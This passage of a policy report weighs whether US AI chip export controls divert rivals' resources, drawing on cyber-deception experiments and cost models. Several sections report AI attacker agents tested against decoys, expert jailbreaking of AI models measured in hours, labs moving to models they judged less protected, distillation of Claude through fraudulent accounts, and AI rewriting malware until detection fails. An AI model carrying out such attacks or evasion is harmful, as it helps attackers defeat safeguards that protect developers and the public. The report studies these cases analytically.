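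The choice between the readings therefore depends heavily on when AI is likely to matter most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 can accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for a lead now. If the important advances come later, the same controls may have lost the United States a customer and created a rival during the years when the lead mattered least.

### DeepSeek and the uses of scarcity

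Scarce chips also give Chinese engineers a reason to get more out of each one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, to comply with the first controls. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but its links to other chips run at less than half the speed. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so slow links leave them idle some of the time.

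DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes several ways of dealing with this. The model has 671 billion parameters, but most of them are split among many small sub-networks, called experts, and only about 37 billion are used for any one piece of text. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so data has to move between them. DeepSeek's engineers limited each piece of text to experts on at most four servers. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and scheduled the work so that data moved while the other units were calculating. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the intermediate results that the model stores for text it has already processed.

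The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. The engineers spent much of their time working around slow links that an American laboratory would not have had, so this is diversion in the strict sense. But that work produced methods that remain useful when better chips arrive.

Some of DeepSeek's later work suits Huawei's hardware in particular. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current large system has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans systems with more than 8,000. A mixture-of-experts model fits such a system well because each chip has to hold and run only a few experts.

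It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because of limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's own priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls it an open question whether China favours cheap, widely used models by choice or out of necessity. Efficient models also sell well in a country where customers pay little for AI, so DeepSeek might have done some of the same work even with unlimited chips.

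Most of these gains spread to unrestricted competitors. DeepSeek published its methods and released the weights of its models, so American companies could use them too. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do, a country with 16 times as much compute keeps that advantage. Investors missed this in January 2025, when they sold shares in American technology companies because they thought cheap training had made Nvidia's chips unnecessary. Mint's *A year after the DeepSeek crash* (2026) recounts how more efficient models instead raised demand for AI, which helped justify American spending on data centres.

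Knowledge also flows towards China. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a large difference in compute.

A constant ratio is less reassuring if the concern is a particular dangerous capability. Suppose designing a certain cyberweapon takes a model trained on 100,000 chips. If engineers cut that to 25,000, it hardly matters that the United States could train the same model 16 times over. Chip controls designed to preserve a lead may do so while also encouraging efficiency that brings such a capability within reach of more countries and companies.

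### Weapons that need little compute

A rival that cannot build the largest models could turn to military AI that doesn't need them. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticize American policy for assuming that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. They argue that compute controls restrict only the most expensive route to AI weapons, while an adversary can build useful ones with specialized data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware.

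The paper's main battlefield example is Ukraine, whose armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The Chinese example is Zhousidun, a collection of images created to train a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Such a model could help a missile hit a ship, and limits on data-centre chips would not prevent anyone from training one.

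These examples show that low-compute weapons exist and that chip controls do not restrict them, but not that the controls caused engineers or money to move into such weapons. Gupta and Reddie offer no evidence of a change in Chinese military spending or staffing after 2022. Ukraine, which faced no such restriction, chose small models because they work on drones. China has the same reason to want them, so its military would probably develop them even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

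Displacement is still possible. By Schelling's reasoning, a control that moved skilled engineers from chatbots to anti-ship missiles would be a failure even if it imposed huge costs. People at laboratories that run out of compute are the most likely to move. Hindustan Times quotes a Shanghai investor who worries that they might take other jobs or leave the country. Their emigration would weaken China, but the United States would be worse off if they joined a missile programme.

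The argument for compute controls is stronger for weapons that depend on large models. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos as a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyberattacks may become, and Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tests suggests that Chinese models are further behind in cyber skills than in web programming. The controls may therefore slow China's progress in cyber operations but not in target recognition. How much they protect the United States depends on which would matter more in a war.

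### Observations that would separate the two readings

The November rule on renting chips abroad will provide an early test of how well domestic chips can replace overseas compute, once its grace period for existing suppliers ends on 17 February 2027. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to sources who spoke to Reuters, Zhipu's next main model, GLM-5.5, may slip into 2027. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas compute. If Washington enforces the rule and Chinese models are still only about seven months behind at the end of 2027, domestic chips will probably have been a better substitute than Feith expects. A tighter limit on distillation over the same period would make the result easier to interpret.

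A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would attract attention but show little about whether the country's chip industry can supply everyone else, because a government or a rich company can concentrate scarce chips on one project and accept the expense. The delivery company Meituan says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

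Production in 2028 would be better evidence, because the stockpile of foreign memory will be gone by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia that year using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei reached 10 percent without smuggling, the redirected money would have built much more production capacity than the first reading suggests.

Huawei's sales to customers who can also buy from Nvidia would show whether it could survive without protection. A lasting competitor would win large orders in countries where Nvidia also sells, and would keep its Chinese customers if Beijing allowed imports of Nvidia's H200. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

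## Experiments and field data on attackers: lost time and changed targets

Nobody can observe what Huawei's customers would have bought since 2022 if there had been no chip controls. Computer security researchers can establish a baseline more easily, by having some attackers work on a protected network and others on an unprotected one, then comparing how the two groups spend their time. Many of these experiments use decoys, which are fake machines, files or passwords meant only to attract intruders.

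### Professional testers and decoys

*The Tularosa Study* describes an experiment with more than 130 red teamers, professionals who attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each red teamer spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. About half also faced 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but were impossible to break into. The researchers warned some red teamers in each half that there might be deception on the network.

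The last two columns of the table give averages per tester. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on unpatched Windows machines.

| Decoys | Warning | Testers | Successful attacks reported | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Testers who faced decoys targeted an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for testers who faced none. Of their commands that named a particular machine, 52 percent named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so choosing at random would have given about the same result. Testers who faced decoys without being warned saw 3,015 failure messages from the EternalBlue exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these testers blamed themselves or their tools and tried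 again.

The decoys still worked when testers were warned. Warned testers aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned testers did, and some searched for the deception. The only tester who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for decoys.

The evidence on delay is weaker. Warned testers took an average of 175 minutes to target their first real machine, compared with 129 for unwarned testers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen testers without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, a difference that fell just short of significance. The decoys worked better as alarms, since every tester who faced them set one off before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

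### AI agents and decoys

AI agents, models that can run commands and act on the results, also waste effort on decoys. In an early test in *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. Two successes are too few to show that the decoys prevented theft, but about 90 percent of the agent's commands went to decoys.

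*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that diverts attackers to an isolated copy of a web application. An AI model first reads the application's code and plans fake pages and passwords to suit it. Anyone who uses one of these is almost certainly an intruder, so a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy. On 40 test applications with serious flaws, the method cut the number that Claude Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 to five. For ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were already using, the number fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, it fell from 15 to none.

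In about half of its runs against this defence, ARTEX carried out the full break-in on the copy instead of the real application. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 runs, so a human operator could have lost more time acting on it. For each application, planning the decoys cost the defender about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes. However, an attacker that changes its identity might start again as a new visitor, and the decoys have no effect on requests that reach the real application before the router identifies the intruder.

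Decoys add less protection where the defender could have fixed the flaw. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a small AI model against a mock records service that leaked its own access key. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions. Closing the leak prevented every theft, with or without a fake key planted in its place. The fake key did let the service identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, another model ignored every decoy and used the real leak, because nothing forced it to look elsewhere. In a later trial, an AI agent with permission to use the service picked up the fake key and lost its access, which is a drawback for the defender.

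The two results are compatible. Roh and colleagues' defender does not know where the flaw is and so cannot fix it, and the router protects the application by diverting the attacker away from it. Decoys protect less when they are placed alongside a flaw that remains open to attack. Roh and colleagues cite one such system, AgentTrap, which reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

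None of these experiments measured how much the attacker spent. ARTEX had at most 25 minutes per application, so the defender's $2 might have wasted a lot of the attacker's computing or very little. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the two sides by dividing the effort an attacker uses up, weighted by how much that attacker matters, by the defender's total burden, including staff time and added risk. They cut the defender's cost per session by about 63 percent compared with a decoy run entirely by an AI model. They have not yet measured the attacker's effort, which a defender can only infer from evidence such as time spent and commands typed.

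They also give a formula for whether an attacker will continue:

value of continuing = *p* × *q* × *V* − *C*,

where *p* is the attacker's estimated chance of reaching its target, *q* is how genuine and useful it expects the contents to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, *V* is what the contents are worth to it, and *C* is the cost of the operation. Suppose a criminal values some files at $100,000, has a 20 percent chance of reaching them and is sure they are real. The operation is worth up to $20,000. If decoys halve both the chance and the confidence, it is worth only $5,000, and a criminal who would have to spend $8,000 gives up. An intelligence service that values the same files at $10 million would still pay up to $500,000.

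The criminal in this example is deterred and keeps the $8,000, while the intelligence service continues to spend. Diversion therefore works best on the attackers who care most about the target, and they are also the hardest to stop. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude that deception cannot impose enough cost to make a mission-driven adversary give up. They see the value of deception against such an adversary in the delay it causes and in what the defender learns.

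### How long safeguards on AI models last

Safeguards on AI models also slow attackers down. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time that the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

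In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This may have been a different kind of test, so it is not good evidence that progress has stalled.

Six hours of expert work is a small drain on an attacker. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost $1,200. This is also mostly a fixed cost, because a universal jailbreak remains useful until the developer closes the gap. If the developer closed it every week and the attacker had to start again each time, the cost would rise to about $62,000 a year. That could discourage a lone criminal but would be unlikely to discourage a state. People with less skill than the institute's testers would presumably take longer, unless they could get a working method from someone else.

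An attacker can also switch models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or the Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable. Attackers may have chosen older models because the newer ones had stronger safeguards, or because the older ones were cheaper or already part of their tools. Fable 5 also came out partway through the period, which may partly explain its absence from the other cases.

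The clearest case of switching involves Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker. The safeguards delayed Zhipu for some time and protected Fable, but they also made another American company the main target. A government that wanted to keep these skills out of China would see much less gain in this than Anthropic might.

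Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user who runs such a model on private hardware has no account that a company could close. Attackers who switch no longer appear in the threat reports of companies like Anthropic, so those reports cannot show how many have done so.

Safeguards on a model can make attackers spend fewer resources when there are good alternatives to that model. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, ARTEX, running on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, broke into 20 of the 40 unprotected applications, while Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26. The two attackers used different software, so this is only a rough comparison of the models. But an attacker who can get most of the same results with another model has little reason to spend weeks getting round the safeguards on the better one.

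### Distillation through false accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories that want to train on its answers have to use resellers and false accounts. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three of these laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September the numbers were much larger. The figure for Alibaba comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

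| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million between May and July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Even so, closing accounts does not seem to have exhausted any of the attackers. In February, Anthropic described networks of resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Losing one account cannot have mattered much to Zhipu, which put about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or roughly 2,800 per account.

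Nobody has published what all this cost the Chinese companies. If a replacement account cost $50, which is only a guess, the 24,000 accounts in the February report would have cost $1.2 million. The companies also paid for their use of Claude, and some of that money presumably reached Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

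Engineers' time may be the larger expense. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies had moved from simply extracting a model's reasoning to multi-stage processes that included large-scale data cleaning. Some of this work would have been unnecessary if American companies had shown their models' full reasoning. But Zhipu had Claude clean much of the material, so its own engineers did not do all the extra work.

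DeepSeek and Moonshot also revealed secrets to an American company, probably without meaning to. Anthropic found that both had passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. This exposed surveillance data from a user probably linked to the Chinese military and working passwords for a Russian government database. The exposed material may have been worth more to the United States than anything the two companies spent on accounts.

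The gains to the companies were probably much larger than the costs. The three American agencies say that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced the cost of training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvements "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say exactly how large they were. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data taken from American models. However, they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both, so data from it can have helped only later versions.

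These accusations come from competitors of the Chinese companies and from the US government. If they are broadly right, the access limits made copying more difficult but left it far cheaper than independent research. The limits also have drawbacks for the side that uses them. Anthropic now shows customers summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and can require identity checks when it suspects abuse. The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers to suspected distillers, which would give worse answers to honest customers who were wrongly suspected.

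### Displacement among terrorists and criminals

Researchers documented moves like Zhipu's long before AI companies faced them. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly figures for international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model in which a change in one kind of attack could affect the others. After American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, skyjackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. After the United States strengthened protection for its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell, but assassinations elsewhere increased.

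Metal detectors may not explain all of the fall in skyjackings, since the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers. The rise in other attacks still matters for any claim about diversion. A terrorist group that switches from planes to hostages on the ground may lose some time and training, but whether the public is safer depends on how much harm the new attacks do. The same applies if a rival moves into weapons that need little compute.

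The evidence from ordinary crime is more hopeful. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Of the 574 separate checks for side effects in these evaluations, 26 percent found that crime moved to another place, time, target or method, and 27 percent found that crime also fell where there was no new protection. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes of these effects, displacement tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime.

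One explanation for the benefits to unprotected targets is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. In the Tularosa experiment, the 28 testers who were told about deception but faced none were in a similar position. They reported fewer successful attacks than the testers who had been told nothing, and one of them wrote of spending most of the day going down rabbit holes in a network "filled with deception". But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for this group. They suspect their simulated network was too tidy, with too few ordinary faults that a tester could mistake for a trap.

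Limits on AI models probably resemble the metal detectors more than the street lights. A user can learn within minutes whether a model refuses a request, and trying another model requires no travel and little new skill. An unprotected model is therefore unlikely to benefit much from another model's safeguards. Distillation may be different, because a laboratory that suspects a developer of subtly changing its model's answers has to check the data it collects, perhaps including data from developers that changed nothing.

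### Costs in cyber operations between states

American strategists disagree about whether a state's cyber operations should aim to impose costs on adversaries. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition*, regard the costs as a by-product. They expect states to keep hacking each other regardless of threats, because their networks are always connected and hacking can bring large gains with little risk of war. In their view, a state becomes safer by acting first, exploiting its adversaries' weaknesses and fixing its own. Its adversaries then have to spend money and effort catching up.

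Fischerkeller and Harknett's main example is the defence of the 2018 US midterm elections. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, reportedly broke into the systems of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns. It made its presence known rather than staying hidden to watch. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that Russia then shifted effort from influencing the election to defending its systems. This is close to Schelling's account of diversion, in which a threat diverts a rival's resources only if the rival notices it. But Fischerkeller and Harknett can only describe what the agency's staff likely did next, and they do not estimate how much time the staff lost.

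In *Cost Imposition Is the Point*, Valeriano (2020) argues that imposing costs is the core of the American cyber strategy set out by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which he advised. The commission's report uses the phrase "impose costs" 27 times. The aim is to convince an adversary that its operations will lose it more than they gain. Valeriano says that hacking rises and falls with diplomatic and military crises rather than staying constant, which leaves room to influence an adversary's decisions. He also wants someone independent to judge the results, so that the organisation that launches an operation is not the only one to define its success.

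Fischerkeller and Harknett would check whether intruders spend less time in American networks and do less damage there, while Valeriano would check whether the adversary changes its behaviour. A large estimate of the adversary's expenses would satisfy neither side.

AI may also be reducing some of these losses. Fischerkeller and Harknett point out that Cyber Command publishes malware it has found, which forces the attackers to write new versions. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that a hacking group resembling the Russia-linked Midnight Blizzard had used AI to automate this work. The group's system detected when security software had flagged its malware, then rewrote the code until the software no longer caught it. Publishing malware might now use up only a little of an attacker's computing power instead of its programmers' time.

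The Tularosa results are a poor guide to what a state would lose. More than half of the testers said their usual assignments last a week or longer, but in the experiment they had one day and faced no consequences if caught. A state can wait, hire more people or try again with other tools. The hours its hackers lose also count as diversion only if they would otherwise have attacked something else that mattered. Organisations can also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

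## How to weigh diverted resources against direct costs

A government deciding on a restriction has to compare different kinds of effects: chips the rival never gets, money the rival diverts, lost sales for domestic companies, and friction with allies. Each should be judged by how it affects the government's own country, even if the only figures available are the rival's budgets. Adding up what each side spends is not enough because, as Schelling showed, a rival's spending can leave the other side better off, worse off or unaffected.

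### The terms of the balance

If "us" means the side taking the measure, the balance is

direct effect + value to us of what the rival gave up − value to the rival of what it built − our own costs − allies' costs − added risk of conflict.

What the rival built counts only to the extent that it harms us. Chips that guide missiles would count in full, while chips for washing machines might not count at all.

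Analysts can easily count the same loss twice. If a rival's laboratory trains a weaker model because it has fewer chips, that loss is part of the direct effect and should not appear again among the things the rival gave up. A fall in a chipmaker's share price mostly reflects investors' estimate of its lost future profits, so it should not be added to those lost profits.

Deciding which costs to count is harder. Ekman wants to include crews, bases, supporting equipment and secret programmes, as well as whatever the rival could have bought instead. In his example, Germany began building a fleet around 1900 to deter Britain and so had two fewer army corps, which might have been more useful in the First World War than the ships were. But he also repeats Schelling's warning that an account limited to one weapon leaves out the sacrifices elsewhere that the strategy is meant to cause, while one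 covering the whole rivalry is too vague to show who gained.

The result also depends on the period the comparison covers. The Soviet Union introduced new fighters in 1970 and 1975, the United States answered with the F-15 and F-16 in 1976 and 1978, and the Soviet Union replied with the MiG-29 and Su-27 in 1983 and 1985. Ekman asks which of these dates the comparison should start and end with, since each side looks like the victim just after the other has introduced new fighters. Similarly, an account of the chip controls that ends in 2026 would include most of China's spending on new factories but very little of what those factories will produce.

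### An invented example

Suppose a government restricts sales of AI chips, and its rival announces a programme worth 40 to replace them. The rival had already planned to spend 25 of this, another 9 comes from civilian budgets, and only 6 comes out of military AI spending.

Suppose also that the restriction's direct effect is worth 5 to the government, that the government's own companies lose 4, and that its allies lose 2. The restriction adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war with a loss of 1,000, an expected loss of 1. For simplicity, each unit that leaves the rival's military AI is worth one unit to the government, and the civilian cuts are worth nothing.

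| Term | If the new industry never helps the rival's military | If the new industry later returns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +5 | +5 |
| Military AI the rival gave up | +6 | +6 |
| Military value of what the rival built | 0 | −10 |
| Own costs | −4 | −4 |
| Allies' costs | −2 | −2 |
| Added risk of conflict | −1 | −1 |
| **Balance** | **+4** | **−6** |

Counting the whole announced amount as a gain would put the balance at +38, while counting only the money that left military AI puts it at +4. If 10 later returns to military AI, the balance falls to −6 and the restriction was a mistake. If there is a 40 percent chance that 10 returns, and otherwise none does, the government breaks even on average.

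The later return might deserve less weight because of the delay. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a return of 10 after ten years is worth about 6 today, so the balance would still be about −2. A government that expects the contest to be decided in the next five years might discount the return much more heavily.

The result also depends on the exchange rate between the two sides' resources. If each unit of the rival's military AI were worth only half a unit to the government, the better case would fall from +4 to +1. Without any direct effect, the restriction would lose 1 even if the new industry never helped the rival's military. In this example, diversion adds to the value of a measure that already does some good, but it isn't enough to justify the measure by itself.

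### Estimating how a rival will respond

Before imposing a measure, a government has to predict most of these entries. Batt, Blatchford and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, propose a systematic way to do part of this for weapons. For an action such as deploying an advanced system, analysts estimate how much the opponent would have to change its forces or strategy to be as effective in a future campaign as it was before the action. They then divide the cost of that response by the cost of the action. A ratio above 1 means the action is a viable way to impose costs, and higher ratios are better.

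Chip restrictions allow a rough comparison of diverted resources and direct costs. Suppose a Chinese company had planned to spend $100 million on Nvidia's B300s but has to buy Huawei's chips instead. At the prices and speeds Epoch AI estimates, Huawei's chips provide about 70 percent less computing power for the same money, so the company would need to spend roughly $330 million, or $230 million extra, to get as much as it had planned. Nvidia would lose $100 million of sales, or about $75 million of gross profit at the 74.8 percent margin that Head Topics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B as Huang Scandal Triggers US Chip Policy* reports. The company's extra cost would therefore be about three times Nvidia's lost gross profit.

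Most of the $330 million would go to Huawei and its suppliers, who could use some of it to design better chips, so this is less clear a success for the United States than it looks. The company buying Huawei's chips might also be unable to find that many, or might decide to manage with less. The method gives the price of a full response, which is useful, but the rival may choose a cheaper one. In the invented example, the extra spending is almost 4 times the government's own costs (15 to 4), whether the final balance is +4 or −6.

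A ratio is best used with a list of likely responses, their probabilities and the budgets that would pay for them. The Pentagon's Competitive Strategies office similarly planned for both main and alternative Soviet reactions in the 1980s. For chip controls, the comparisons of restricted and unrestricted Chinese firms can provide some of the probabilities, though mostly for older measures.

### What lost sales cost American chipmakers

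ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates the first-year cost to American chip companies of losing some or all of their sales in China, using 2024 as the baseline.

| Share of Chinese sales lost | US sales lost | US research spending lost | Sales gained by Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion | $2.3 billion |
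| 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion | $9.1 billion |

The last row describes a complete break that has not happened. It would cut the industry's research spending by about a quarter and its American workforce by more than 80,000 jobs. The actual controls are much narrower, so one of the milder rows is probably a better guide to their effects.

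ITIF expects firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan to pick up more than 80 percent of the sales that American firms lose. For the alliance as a whole, most of the American loss would therefore be a transfer between members. But ITIF assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, which lets it block many of those allied sales too. When it does use the rule, allied firms gain less, and Chinese buyers have to turn to Chinese suppliers or go without.

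The research losses follow from another assumption, that companies always spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending at 30 leading chip companies. In the two years after the October 2022 controls, the affected companies spent 68 percent more on research than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. CSIS does not conclude that the controls helped. The affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres during a boom, and they might have spent more if they had kept their Chinese customers. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, when there was no such boom, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies.

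Many of the companies with the most to lose help to fund ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Anthropic, which wants strict controls. A sceptical reader can easily redo the model's arithmetic with other assumptions, so the funding is a reason to check the assumptions rather than ignore the results.

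Nvidia's accounts give mixed evidence about the direct cost of restrictions. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the 2025 restriction on its H20 chip, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). But in November 2026 it announced quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, more than double those of a year earlier. If Nvidia can sell every chip TSMC makes for it, losing a Chinese customer costs it little as long as another buyer pays a similar price. The loss would be much larger if demand elsewhere weakened.

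Some losses may take years to appear. The New York Fed study of American suppliers found that companies affected by the controls also avoided Chinese firms that were under no restriction, and formed no new relationships with firms in allied countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that foreign buyers may prefer suppliers less likely to burden them with future restrictions. Earlier US export rules on satellites led foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that US firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, though other changes in the industry may account for some of that fall.

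### The stock market in November 2026

Share prices are one of the few immediate signs of what investors expect a restriction to cost. On 16 November, when the Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips abroad, shares in AMD, Micron and Broadcom fell 4 to 7.6 percent, and Asianet Newsable's *AMD, MU, SKHY, AVGO* attributed the drop to the rule. Nvidia fell 4.1 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 2.5 percent, but *US-Chip-Exportregel* (2026), a German report for investors, relays an account that blamed these falls on a scandal at Nvidia.

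Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the rule came out. On 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell again after a report that US regulators were reviewing the company's accounting. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, they rose 31 percent, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). That rise was several times larger than the fall on the day the rule came out, so the November prices mostly reflect events at one company and are a poor measure of what the rule cost.

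The possible damage is still large, because investors now depend heavily on chipmakers. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint notes that chipmakers make up 13 percent of the S&P 500 but should provide more than half of its earnings growth next year. AMD made 22 percent of its 2025 revenue in China. The columnist thinks the United States will have to pay "a hefty price" for squeezing Chinese AI, but does not estimate how much of that price would come from the rule.

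Share prices in Asia are a little easier to interpret. On 17 November Alibaba fell 5 percent and Tencent 3 percent, while SMIC, the chipmaker that would gain from redirected orders, rose 7 percent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and help the Chinese chip industry. The first is the direct effect, and the second is the later return to be weighed against it.

### Costs to Southeast Asia

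Some of the heaviest losses that day were in countries that are neither the rival nor the side taking the measure. Latiff and Kok report in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that two Malaysian companies that build data centre infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, lost nearly 20 percent of their value. Malaysia has approved $95 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and Thailand has attracted about $22.6 billion. Not all of this investment depends on Chinese customers, and an approved project may never go ahead.

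Lenders are also at risk. They have lent about $49 billion against the region's data centres in three years, and would lose up to $4.9 billion if a tenth of it went unpaid. In late November, Nvidia suspended some orders from data centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until Washington explained how to get licences. The suspension could delay even projects that have no Chinese customers.

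American-owned operators appear to be exempt from the suspension. The rule itself also exempts shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if they meet its reporting requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Puts NVIDIA and Southeast*. These exemptions make sense if Washington finds its own companies easier to supervise. They also give those companies an advantage over local competitors, so some of the business Southeast Asian companies lose may go to American ones.

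Enforcement is another burden. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* quotes an analyst who thought Malaysia was trying to avoid becoming a target of export controls itself. Malaysia still became a target 16 months later.

### What CoCom achieved and what it cost

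The export controls coordinated by CoCom, a Cold War committee, are the longest test of a similar policy. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo "probably" constrained the Soviet military significantly. Both judgements concern the direct effect of the controls, and even that is hard to separate from the weakness of the Soviet economy.

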